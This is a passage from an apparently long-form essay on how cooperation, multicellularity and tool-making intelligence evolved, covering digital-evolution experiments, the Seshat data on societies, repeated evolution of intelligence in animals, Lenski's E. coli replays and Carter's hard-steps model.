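So the first steps are easy when living in a group is an advantage. The experiments don't show how often that is true in nature, because the researchers made it true every day. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* says that selection for fast settling isn't meant to copy any natural environment. The later steps are much harder to reproduce. Over 600 rounds of selection, snowflake clusters have become up to 20,000 times larger, but nothing like an animal. Biologists count between 13 and more than 25 origins of multicellularity in nature, depending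 on the definition, and only a few of those lineages produced complex bodies.

### Programs that copy and steal

Yeast starts with genes and a way to copy them, but computer experiments can start without either. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's "soup" of random programs. The researchers usually used 131,072 strings and gave them no goal. Within 16,000 rounds, self-copying programs had taken over in 40% of runs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copier arose by chance even after billions of executions, although a handwritten copier often spread through the soup. Whether copying appears therefore depends heavily on the language the experimenters choose.

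Agüera y Arcas regards mergers as the main source of growing complexity, but more recent work he co-authored with his own group weakens the evidence from the soup. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a test that detects the first copier rather than waiting for one to take over. The soup went through about 5 million programs on average before producing a copier, compared with 29 million when the researchers drew completely random strings. But when they drew strings with a higher share of working instructions, they needed as few as 94,000.

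Knierim and colleagues also blocked mergers, which they defined as copying neighbouring bytes that had not been copied together before. When they tightly limited how far mergers could build on earlier ones, copiers still appeared but no longer took over the soup. Interaction between programs thus matters for spreading a copier, but is not an especially good way to find one. They conclude that self-copying can arise without mergers.

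None of this involves cooperation in any ordinary sense. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) added a conflict of interest in *Tapes Together Strong*. They started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs, written in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. Running an instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction.

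One instruction steals energy from the partner. It is 80% efficient, so if the partner loses 10 units, the thief gains 8 and 2 disappear. The table gives a program's change in energy after one meeting, where ε is the energy it receives, L the number of instructions it needs to copy itself, c the energy each instruction uses, δ the energy a thief takes and α the efficiency of theft. The example numbers use ε = 24, L = 11, c = 1, δ = 16 and α = 0.8.

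| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| **Program does not steal** | ε − Lc = 13 | ε − Lc − δ = −3 |
| **Program steals** | ε − Lc + αδ = 25.8 | ε − Lc − (1 − α)δ = 9.8 |

A program gets more energy by stealing, whatever its partner does. But two programs that steal from each other end up with 9.8 units each, while two that leave each other alone get 13. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In standard models of it, cheats take over if individuals meet at random and can't remember one another.

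In this experiment, stealing stayed rare even among randomly paired programs, as long as every program received the same energy. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves drain the energy that they and their partners need to run. The thieves then slow down, which gives mutations more time to break them before they finish copying. Programs that don't steal build up reserves, run faster and can overwrite a thief before it finishes copying.

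In a set of runs that made stealing easier to evolve, thieves made up about a fifth of the population on average. The share was much the same whether theft was 25% or 95% efficient, so waste alone can't be what limits stealing. A simpler model suggests that timing matters. Thieves take over if the energy they have just stolen helps them win the contest over which program gets copied, but they lose to programs that don't steal if the contest depends on the energy each program had before they met. When Jha and colleagues let the timing evolve as well, programs that didn't steal took over unless mutual theft increased the total amount of energy, and even then the programs that didn't steal kept a substantial share.

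The result also depended on other rules. In a variant where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took a fixed amount, stealing spread through much of the population. When some places supplied more energy than others, populations whose programs were paired at random survived but stayed simple and short of energy. Populations on a grid, where programs met only their neighbours, developed more complex code and kept much more energy.

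Hamilton's rule may explain why neighbours do better. On a grid, a program's neighbours are often copies of it, so their relatedness is high. Mixing the population removes this advantage. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports a similar effect in another digital world, where even a little migration between groups greatly reduced the division of labour within them.

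These programs may also not be cooperating at all. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal energy while copying itself, but it still reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's. Most people wouldn't call that cooperative, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation in their sense doesn't mean harmlessness.

Another version comes closer to the ordinary meaning of cooperation. Programs earned energy by adding numbers, either alone or by using a partner's number too. If both chose the joint sum, each received 6 times the basic energy supply. If both worked alone, each received 5 times. If one worked alone while its partner did the joint sum, it received 7 times and the partner 2. Most programs still came to do the joint sum. But when they could no longer read the partner's number directly and had to evolve a way to communicate it, joint success fell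 sharply.

### Mutual gain and war in human societies

Robert Wright's *Nonzero* applies the idea of mutual gain to human history. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain, unlike in poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. In one of Wright's examples, the Shoshone of the western United States usually foraged as separate families but came together to hunt rabbits with nets too large for one family to manage. He argues that new technology, especially for moving goods and information, keeps creating opportunities for mutual gain, and that societies which organise themselves to use them tend to outcompete those that don't.

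The prisoner's dilemma shows that the argument also needs some way to limit cheating. The two programs in the table may get no benefit from mutual restraint if each does better by stealing, and people face the same problem when they trade with strangers. Courts, contracts and reputations help people collect gains they would otherwise lose to cheating, and so do for a society some of what the immune system does for a body. Mutual gain gives people a reason to build such institutions, but does not guarantee that they will succeed.

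The best-known attempt to measure the growth of societies uses Seshat, a historical and archaeological databank. In 2018, Peter Turchin and colleagues analysed 414 societies from 30 regions over the last 10,000 years. They grouped 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of government and systems for recording information. These characteristics were so closely related that a single measure of complexity captured about three quarters of the variation. On every continent the data covered, societies with more people also tended to have more officials, more writing and more elaborate infrastructure.

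In 2022, Turchin and colleagues compared 17 possible causes of this growth. The best-supported explanation combined more productive agriculture with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. A society with mounted neighbours had to organise on a larger scale or risk being conquered. Military technology is only an indirect measure of warfare, and the records for early societies are patchy. In 2021, members of the Seshat project retracted a paper on religion after critics objected to its treatment of missing evidence. Still, the finding fits the biology, in which competition between groups can favour cooperation within them. Wright also argued that war encouraged cooperation in this way.

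The data measure scale and organisation, which are not quite the same as cooperation. An empire may be large because its subjects benefit from peace and trade, or because its army kills those who try to leave, and a census would count slaves and citizens alike. Larger societies do require many people to coordinate their work, but Wright's argument requires them to gain from it, which is harder to infer from the number of officials.

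### Is a society an individual?

Even the largest and most organised state has not gone through a transition in individuality. People still reproduce as individuals, and most members of a large society are not close relatives. A family can emigrate and raise its children in a new country, but a liver cell can't move to another animal and reproduce there. States sometimes split or copy each other's institutions, but they have no equivalent of the egg from which a new body develops. Rainey considers it "challenging, but not impossible" to argue that humans are the product of such a transition. He thinks it very unlikely that we will come to live like termites, though he takes a future merger of humans and AI more seriously.

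Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues count cumulative culture, meaning learned skills that improve over generations, as a major transition. But they observe that the parts usually become simpler during transitions, perhaps because simple parts are easier to control. Mitochondria lost genes, and many cells in an animal's body do only a few jobs. People have specialised too, but they can still change occupations, vote against the government or organise a strike.

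The case for human society as a major transition is stronger if it rests on information. In *Major Transitions in Political Order*, DeDeo (2016) describes three changes in how individuals deal with the group. First, animals became able to use facts about the group as a whole. Pigtail macaques, for example, silently bare their teeth to acknowledge another's higher rank, which helps make the group's hierarchy clear to its members. Norms about what everyone ought to do came later, followed by sets of norms that support one another. DeDeo attributes these changes to better ways of summarising large amounts of social information. He doesn't try to explain which evolutionary pressures produced them, so we can't judge from his account whether they were likely.

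The general trend that remains is growth in the largest cooperating units, from simple cells to complex cells, bodies, insect colonies and states. Like the rise in maximum complexity, this growth happened in a few lineages while most life stayed single-celled, so it doesn't require a drive towards cooperation everywhere. Some of its gains are also easier to reverse than others. Mitochondria can no longer live alone, but the inhabitants of the Western Roman Empire could still reproduce after it broke up.

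The growth also depended on conditions that could change. Cooperation spread where groups gained from it, where something limited cheating and, in many cases, where groups competed. If war was an important reason states grew, past growth gives little reason to expect cooperation among all of humanity, which has no rival to unite against. Wright hoped that shared dangers such as environmental damage would bring nations together. They might, but the Seshat data best support war as the cause of past growth.

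## How likely a tool-making species was: the evidence from repeated evolution

Premise 2 is the claim that a tool-making species was likely to evolve. Our own existence is poor evidence for it because of the observation selection effect, but other animals are better evidence. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) argues that the effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors. Our existence didn't require crows or octopuses to become clever too, so if they did so separately, cleverness is probably not extremely hard to evolve.

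How much this helps premise 2 depends on whether we count using tools, making them, or building up technology. An animal uses a tool when it picks up a stone to crack a nut. It makes a tool when it changes an object to suit a task, for example by stripping the leaves from a twig. A species builds up technology only when later generations improve on the designs they inherited, as people did between the raft and the container ship. Many lineages use tools, fewer make them, and humans are the only living species whose technology has clearly built up.

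### Tools in other animals

The table lists four groups of animals, with the ages that Shulman and Bostrom give for their last common ancestors with humans.

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Example of tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Carrying coconut shells to hide in |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Hunting insects with sticks and leaves |
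| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Swatting flies with branches |
| Chimpanzees | About 6 million years ago | Cracking nuts with stones |

Octopuses are the most striking case. The ancestor they share with us, from which earthworms also descend, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system, so most of what makes an octopus clever must have evolved separately from what makes us clever. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles, and they can remember, communicate by sight and use tools. Elephants are a weaker case because their last common ancestor with us was already a mammal, which means they started with much the same kind of brain as our own ancestors.

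The ability to make tools has also evolved more than once. A captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and they pass on their patterns of tool use. Apes make tools too, and crows and apes almost certainly didn't inherit the skill from their last common ancestor, which lived before the dinosaurs.

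But a species can pass on a skill without improving it. In 2007, Julio Mercader and colleagues described 4,300-year-old stones that chimpanzees had used to crack nuts. Chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones, while people have gone from bronze axes to microchips in the same period.

Mills and colleagues regard the difference between humans and other animals as one of degree. They point out that nearly every ability that seems necessary for technology, including creativity, abstraction and the passing on of learned behaviour, exists in some other lineage. This is a good reason to doubt that any one of these abilities is very hard to evolve. But premise 2 depends on how often all of them occur in one species, and the evidence doesn't show that.

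### The earliest stone tools

*3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya* (Harmand, Lewis and colleagues, 2015) challenged the long-held assumption that only our own genus, *Homo*, made sharp-edged stone tools. The team collected 149 worked stones, although only 19 were still in their original layer of sediment. The tools are about half a million years older than the earliest known *Homo* and 700,000 years older than the oldest Oldowan tools then known. Archaeologists had previously treated the Oldowan, a tradition of simple sharp flakes, as the first stone technology.

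The collection includes pounding tools, large cores from which the makers struck flakes, and stones used as anvils, according to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*. Nobody knows who made them. The site contained no fossils of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees), but a flat-faced species called *Kenyanthropus platyops* lived in the area around that time.

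The evidence from Lomekwi remains controversial, as Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025) note in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*. The site they studied in Kenya, Namorotukunan, is a clearer case of deliberate toolmaking, with three layers of Oldowan tools about 2.75, 2.6 and 2.44 million years old.

Sharp flakes alone aren't proof of toolmaking, because capuchin monkeys and long-tailed macaques produce them by accident when they pound stones. Braun and colleagues compared the Namorotukunan flakes with these accidental ones. Some individual flakes look alike, but the collections differ overall in flake shape and in how the stone broke. The makers also preferred fine-grained rocks such as chalcedony, which fracture predictably. Cut marks on a bone show that they used sharp edges on carcasses.

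Earlier finds were too scattered to show whether hominins handed the method down or kept reinventing it. In 404 Media's *Advanced 2.5 Million-Year-Old Tools May Rewrite Human History*, Braun says that repeated reinvention made sense when the record was so patchy. The long, continuous record at Namorotukunan suggests instead that hominins passed the knowledge on.

It also suggests that they hardly improved their technique, which stayed much the same across the three layers. Those layers span about 300,000 years, roughly as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed. So these hominins had reached the second stage, and probably copied one another, but showed little sign of the third. A species can evidently make good tools for a very long time without developing a technology that grows.

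Local conditions also mattered. Rivers carrying suitable cobbles reached this area only about 2.7 million years ago, when the climate was becoming drier. Braun and colleagues suggest that as open country spread, tools became more useful for getting foods such as meat and bone marrow. They also caution that the absence of older tools here may reflect a shortage of stone rather than a lack of skill.

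### Two routes to a complex brain

Crows and parrots have brains weighing between 1 and 25 grams, while a chimpanzee's weighs about 400, but *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* describes the birds' cognitive abilities as on a par with those of great apes. The birds may not be a separate case of these abilities evolving, however. If birds and mammals both inherited the relevant brain circuits from the ancestor they shared more than 300 million years ago, those circuits evolved only once.

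Studies published in *Science* in February 2025 suggest that the brain circuits birds and mammals use for cognition evolved separately. The studies examined the pallium, a region of the forebrain that has a layered cortex in mammals but consists mostly of clusters of cells in birds. Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles. According to *Rethinking brain evolution*, a news report on the research, the neurons that perform cognitive tasks arise in different places and at different times in bird and mammal embryos. That would be surprising if both groups had simply kept a circuit from their common ancestor.

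The finished circuits are nevertheless similar. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) calls the studies the best evidence yet that birds and mammals evolved the neural pathways behind intelligence independently. We should expect independent evolution to produce similar circuits if only a few arrangements of neurons work well for complex tasks and evolution can reach them from different starting points.

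The separation isn't complete, however. Birds and mammals share most of their types of inhibitory neurons, the cells that dampen the activity of others, while the excitatory neurons of the pallium have diverged. Their circuits therefore evolved partly from inherited components. The evidence also bears only indirectly on toolmaking. Chickens don't make tools, and one of the *Science* papers listed by the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience deals specifically with sensory circuits.

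### Would life turn out the same way again?

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life and playing it again. He thought the result would be very different each time, because every outcome depends on the particular events before it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way this can happen. Some mutations help an organism only if it already has certain others, so two populations that started out identical can evolve differently if only one of them acquires the earlier mutations.

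The British palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris reached the opposite conclusion. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that evolution repeatedly produces the same few solutions, and that intelligence is one of them. Flight evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. Sabre-toothed predators evolved among both marsupials and placental mammals. His 2010 article *Evolution* extends the argument to microbes, citing the rotating motors that bacteria and archaea evolved separately for swimming.

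Part of this disagreement is about how specifically to define the outcome. A replay could fail to produce humans, or even primates, and still produce something that builds machines. The astronomer Carl Sagan was interested in the "functional equivalent of humans", which he defined as any creatures able to build and operate radio telescopes. Premise 2 is about this broader kind of outcome, so Gould's doubts about a second *Homo sapiens* don't refute it. Conway Morris still has to show that machine-building intelligence belongs on the list with flight and sabre teeth.

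Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, argues against a claim he heard from Frank Drake, who pioneered the search for radio signals from other civilisations, that the fossil record shows brains growing steadily in all varieties of animals. The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalisation quotient, which divides brain weight by body weight raised to a power of about 2/3 or 3/4. With a power of 2/3, an animal eight times as heavy as another needs a brain four times as heavy to have the same quotient. The quotient is scaled so that the average for living mammals is 1, and humans score about 8.

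Lineweaver objects that we chose this trait because we have an extreme amount of it. An elephant could draw a similar graph of relative nose length and conclude that evolution tends towards trunks. On his version of the brain graph, most lineages stayed at about the same quotient after they split from ours. The exceptions are birds, dolphins and the group containing hoofed mammals and carnivores.

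He explains these exceptions by shared ancestry. Dolphins and humans separated about 85 million years ago, so for about 98% of the history of life they had the same ancestors and accumulated the same genetic machinery, including genes that control the growth of heads and brains. In his view, both species evolved large brains using this shared machinery, so their brains are weak evidence about what would evolve on planets where life never had it.

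This is a good objection to extrapolating from dolphins to aliens. It is weaker against the claim that intelligence evolves readily once animals have nervous systems, because for most of that shared history our ancestors had no neurons. Shared ancestry also explains the octopus's intelligence much less well than the dolphin's, since the last common ancestor of octopuses and humans had little brain to pass on.

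Lineweaver's objection is stronger for the last stage, which leads to technology. Dolphins have had large brains for around 20 million years without building anything, perhaps because they live underwater and have no hands. Octopuses have arms, but after some 600 million years of evolving separately from our ancestors, they don't seem close to developing technology either. He argues that if humanlike intelligence were generally useful, animals on different continents should have evolved it independently.

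The biologist Ernst Mayr made a similar point in a debate with Sagan. Animals alone include more than 28 phyla (the main divisions of the animal kingdom), and high intelligence clearly evolved in only one of them. But many failures don't show that success was unlikely for the planet as a whole. Suppose that 1,000 lineages each had an independent 1 in 500 chance of producing a tool-making species. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. If each had a one in a million chance, the chance of at least one success would be about 0.1%. Nearly all the lineages fail in both cases, so we can't tell from the failures alone which case is ours.

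### A real replay in bacteria

Nobody can rerun the history of animals, but the American biologist Richard Lenski has repeatedly evolved bacteria from the same starting point. In 1988, he started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. They live on glucose in flasks that also contain citrate, which this species normally can't use as food when oxygen is present.

One population evolved the ability to use citrate after about 31,500 generations, or 15 years. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that it was still the only one of the twelve with this ability after 30 years. The change might have taken so long because it needed a single extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any population at any time, or because it needed earlier mutations that happened to accumulate in that population.

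Lenski's group could test this because they had regularly frozen samples. In 2008, Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported restarting evolution from different points in the successful population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability again. At least one mutation that made the ability more likely to evolve must have appeared by about generation 20,000, long before any cell could use citrate well.

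This supports Gould's view of history, since what the bacteria could readily evolve depended on what had already happened to them. Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep its potential for the change until competition subsided.

Other results fit Conway Morris's view better. All twelve populations evolved to grow faster on glucose, so the general direction of adaptation was repeatable even though the innovation was not. The time citrate use took to evolve also depended heavily on the environment. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues selected *E. coli* directly for citrate use and obtained it repeatedly within about 100 generations. A trait that looks like a fluke under one set of conditions can therefore evolve readily under another. Even under Lenski's conditions, a success rate of one in twelve would produce many successes across thousands of flasks.

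Evolving intelligence is very different from evolving the ability to use citrate, so we can't use the experiment to estimate the odds of a tool-making species. But it does show why counting successes is not enough. Before the reruns, biologists knew the trait had appeared once, but not whether it needed a very rare mutation or a particular history. Humans are also a single success, and we can't rerun our evolution from frozen ancestors.

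### Why a single case is hard to read

Humans may be the reason there is no second technological species. They have driven many species extinct and taken over the role of dominant tool user. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if this is typical, most civilisations will find no comparable species beside them, even if such species evolve easily.

Mills and colleagues use the phrase "pulled up the ladder" for the possibility that humanlike intelligence evolved several times among hominins, or among primates more widely, before our species displaced the others. Researchers still debate whether modern humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals. The broader idea is that an innovation can look improbable simply because the first organisms to evolve it kept others from doing so.

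The argument is limited because humans couldn't have blocked other species before humans existed. Lineweaver asks who occupied the supposed niche for intelligence 500 million years ago. Large-brained dolphins lived for millions of years without human competition, as did the animals of Australia and the Americas before people arrived.

A defender can reply that the first technological species on any planet will always look back on a past without one. That is true, and closing the niche explains why there has been no second, but neither point explains why the first took so long. Mills and colleagues mention that an earlier industrial civilisation might have left traces that are hard to recognise. That gap in the evidence would weaken the claim that we are the first, but it is no reason to believe that such a civilisation existed.

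Other hominins don't clearly add to the count either. Neanderthals made sophisticated tools, but they and modern humans inherited the basic ability from the same tool-making ancestors. The makers of the Lomekwi tools are a more promising second case. Their large, battered cores differ from Oldowan ones, which might mean that two hominin species invented stone flaking separately. But Braun and colleagues expect new finds to narrow the time gap between the two traditions. They also raise the possibility that tool use itself goes back to the ancestor we share with chimpanzees.

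Even two separate inventions of stone flaking would be less informative than two separate origins of intelligence. They would suggest that a hominin, which already had the hands and brain, could readily take up flaking. They wouldn't show how hard it was for hominins to evolve, because both inventors had inherited the results of the same earlier steps. To test those steps, we need lineages that separated from ours before the steps took place.

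Even distantly related species can share advantages inherited from a common ancestor. Eyes are the standard example of repeated evolution, but *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* points out that all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and common regulatory genes such as *PAX6*, both of which the last common ancestor of animals with eyes already had. The dozens of separate origins of the eye may therefore show how easily eyes evolve from these parts without showing how easily the parts themselves evolved. Likewise, the worm that gave rise to both octopuses and humans might have had some obscure genetic feature that made later intelligence possible, and that feature could have arisen by luck.

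### Where the difficulty could still lie

The animal evidence counts heavily against a hard step between the first simple nervous systems and brains like those of crows, elephants and octopuses. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary change that would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If there were one in this stretch of evolution, we would expect only the lineage that led to us to have got past it, but several others did too.

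A presentation hosted by MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, sets out three possibilities that remain:

- Humanlike intelligence evolves relatively easily once animals have nervous systems.
- The last stretch, from the abilities of a crow or chimpanzee to those of a human, is a hard step.
- The common ancestor's nervous system was unusually easy to extend, and we find it in our past because planets without such an ancestor produced no observers.

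Earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, could also have been unlikely. Comparing animals can't show how unlikely they were, because every animal on the list inherited the results of those steps from the same ancestors. Nor can it test the role of conditions that all life on Earth shares, such as the planet's geology and its place in the solar system.

Shulman and Bostrom add that crow or octopus brains might produce clever behaviour by methods that don't scale up to human abilities. If so, the ease with which those brains evolved would be weak evidence about how easily human brains could evolve. The 2025 brain studies make this somewhat less likely for birds, because bird brain circuits resemble those of mammals, but not for octopuses.

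Suppose we start with four hypotheses, each with a 25% probability: the whole path is easy, or it has one hard step, which comes before nervous systems, between simple nervous systems and crow-like brains, or after crow-like brains. If the animal evidence rules out a hard step between simple nervous systems and crow-like brains, and fits the other three hypotheses equally well, each of those rises to about 33%. That still leaves a two-in-three chance of a hard step somewhere.

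We should also consider that humans are alone. Suppose a planet's first tool-makers have only a 50% chance of being alone if the last stretch is easy, but are almost certain to be alone if it is hard. The probability of the easy path then falls back to 25%, and that of a hard last stretch rises to 50%. If humans would have closed the niche in any case, our being alone is not evidence either way, and both figures stay at 33%. The case for premise 2 therefore depends a good deal on niche closure, which more evidence of intelligence in crows can't settle.

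## How likely a tool-making species was: the evidence from timing

Humans appeared late in the period when Earth can support complex life. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old. The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in about a billion years Earth will probably be too hot for complex life, or its air will hold too little carbon dioxide for land plants. Several researchers argue from these dates that beings like us hardly ever evolve. If they are right, premise 2 is false as a claim about planets like Earth, even though a tool-making species did evolve here.

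An argument from dates can also cover steps that comparisons between animals can't test, such as the origin of life and of complex cells.

### Carter's argument

The argument comes from the physicist Brandon Carter. Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, compared three lengths of time:

- the time evolution took to produce a scientific civilisation on Earth, about 4 billion years
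- the time for which the Sun burns steadily, about 10 billion years
- the average time such a civilisation would take to evolve if conditions stayed favourable indefinitely, which nobody knows

The Sun's lifetime and the time evolution took to produce a tool-making species on Earth are surprisingly close. The first depends on gravity and nuclear physics, and the second on mutation, ecology and the complexity of living things, so one could easily have been a thousand times longer than the other.

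Carter then asked what the unknown average might be. If it were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, say 200 million years, civilisations would usually appear while their stars were young. Ours didn't, and Carter could think of no reason for a long delay, so he rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily. An average close to the Sun's lifetime would fit the dates, but it would require a coincidence between two unrelated processes, so he would consider it only if the alternatives failed.

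That left an average much longer than the Sun's lifetime, so on most planets the star would burn out before any civilisation evolved. The few civilisations that did evolve must have done so before their star burned out, and they would have no reason to expect to be extremely early. They would therefore see roughly what we see. Carter concluded that civilisations like ours are probably "exceedingly rare", even if planets like ours are common.

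Carter supported this by estimating that an advantage of only about 1% per generation could produce major changes in a human-sized population within 100,000 years. Evolution therefore took tens of thousands of times longer to reach us than it would have if selection had pushed steadily in our direction. He inferred that selection had been favouring short-term advantages in changing surroundings, which agrees with Gould's view that nothing was driving life towards complexity.

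### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter assumed that most of the changes needed for a civilisation are almost certain to happen in the time available. Only a few, n of them, are hard steps. Suppose that a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in any billion years. The chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. If n such steps have to happen in order, the chance that all of them have happened by time t is approximately

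P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ tⁿ / n!

The chance of completing n hard steps within time t grows as tⁿ. With five hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 32 times as likely to produce a civilisation.

Now consider only the planets that succeed before their habitable window closes at time T. The share of them that have finished by time t is

P(t) / P(T) = (t/T)ⁿ

The λs cancel out, so the share doesn't depend on how hard the steps are, as long as all of them are hard. The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), which leaves T/(n + 1) of the window unused. We would expect the same result from n points dropped at random on a line, because they would cut it into n + 1 pieces with the same average length.

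Carter took T to be the Sun's full lifetime, 10 billion years. One hard step would then leave 5 billion years on average, and five steps would leave only 1.7 billion. Since about half the Sun's life remained, he concluded that there had been one or two hard steps. He suggested the origin of the genetic code and the last advance in the evolution of the brain as candidates.

This surprised him, because the fossil record seems to show a long series of advances towards us. He considered that Earth might become uninhabitable long before the Sun died, which would allow more steps. But he thought it more likely that most of the advances weren't necessary. For example, civilisation might just as well have arisen among animals that lay eggs.

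Later climate models supported the possibility Carter had thought less likely, and reduced the estimated habitable window to between 5 and 6 billion years. This raised estimates of n. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson found in 2008 that four steps fitted best, and Carter argued for five or six in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). The table uses 4.5 billion years elapsed and 1.1 billion left, so T is 5.6 billion years.

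| Hard steps | Average time left (billion years) | Successful planets that finish within 4.5 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 12 | 0.4 | 7% |

Four hard steps match the habitable time Earth has left, but the timing of our arrival would not be very surprising with one step or with seven. The length of the habitable window matters much more than the number of steps. If the window is 10 billion years, as Carter assumed, only 0.4% of planets that complete seven hard steps would do so as early as Earth did.

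### Why a quick step may still be hard

Life seems to have appeared soon after Earth became habitable. According to Inference's *a lonely universe*, Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued in 2002 that we can estimate how probable life is elsewhere from how quickly it appeared here. The economist Robin Hanson had already challenged this kind of argument in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998). He pointed out that if intelligent observers need several hard steps to evolve, they will find that all of those steps happened early enough, however hard they were.

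Hanson illustrates the point with locks. Suppose you have one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trying combinations at random. On average, the locks take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. In those attempts, the two easy locks take close to their usual times. The 1-hour lock takes 12 minutes on average, and the 10-hour and 100-hour locks take about 14 minutes each, with another 14 minutes left at the end. Someone who watched only the successful attempts could tell the easy locks from the hard ones, but could not tell that one hard lock was ten times as hard as another.

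The origin of life could be a hard step even though it happened early. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) argues that the early date might only reflect observers' need for an early start. An extremely quick origin would be evidence against a hard step, because hard steps rarely happen that fast.

The example also shows why we can't use Carter's argument to estimate how rare civilisations are. He calculated that ten steps, each expected to take 100 times the Sun's lifetime, would give a planet less than a 10⁻²⁰ chance of success. If each step were expected to take three times the Sun's lifetime, success would be far more common, but the successful planets would have nearly the same history either way.

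### Estimating how hard the steps were

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate the difficulty anyway in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021). They chose the steps and used the dates to estimate how long each would normally take, rather than assuming that the steps were hard and calculating how many there were. The main versions of their analysis used up to four steps: life (3.8 billion years ago), complex cells (1.8 billion), sexual reproduction (1.2 billion) and human intelligence (roughly now).

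Before looking at the dates, they assumed almost nothing about the expected time for each step, allowing anything from about five minutes (roughly the fastest that bacteria could divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They gave equal probability to each tenfold range within those limits, so a step was as likely to take between 1 and 10 billion years as between 10 and 100 billion. They then updated these probabilities using the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a planet on which every step succeeded.

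The table shows the final probabilities they gave to two possibilities: that an Earth-like planet has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it is habitable, and that this chance is more than one in a trillion.

| Steps included | Over 1%, before using the dates | Over 1%, after | Over one in a trillion, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% |
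| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% |

Our galaxy has very roughly a trillion stars, so we are probably alone in it if one of the versions with three or four steps is right.

Complex cells took about two billion years to evolve from simpler ones, so we can be fairly confident that their expected time was not a million years. But because of the selection effect, the dates fit an expected time of 10¹⁹ years about as well as one of 100 billion. The probability left on extremely long times therefore depends on the longest expected time allowed at the start, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. In a three-step version of their analysis, they would have had to cap each expected time at about 40 billion years to get even a 10% probability that intelligence had a better than 10% chance of evolving.

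They consider such a cap unreasonably low because a step might need a rare combination of features. If 40 features all had to be right at once, and each had an even chance, the odds would be about one in a trillion. Natural selection can avoid these odds when each feature is useful by itself, because it can accumulate them one at a time. So the result depends on whether life, complex cells and language needed features that were useful only in combination, and biologists can't yet tell from the dates or any other evidence.

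Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tested whether a late rise in oxygen could explain the delay. They assumed that one late step couldn't happen until oxygen was plentiful, and that intelligence couldn't evolve until vertebrates lived on land. This made quick steps more plausible, but rates that gave intelligence less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of evolving still had more than 60% of the probability. The result is much more sensitive to how we reason about our own existence than to these limits on timing. The Self-Indication Assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers, would largely reverse it.

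Finding that a step had happened twice would also be strong evidence that it isn't very hard, so they don't treat multicellularity, which evolved many times, as a hard step. An earlier date would be much weaker evidence. Even fossils of complex cells from 3 billion years ago would not rule out an expected time of more than a trillion years.

### Could the steps have been probable?

Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves easily because he could see no reason why it would then have taken so long. Mills and colleagues argue in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (*Science Advances*, February 2025) that Earth's history provides one. They offer a testable alternative with no hard steps, but don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model.

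One comparison covered eight published lists of hard steps, which originally contained two to ten steps each. Every list included the origin of life and the origin of humans, and about half or more included oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells and animal bodies. These five steps come 0.84 billion years apart on average, close to the 0.93 billion years that Carter's model predicts for five hard steps in a window of 5.6 billion years.

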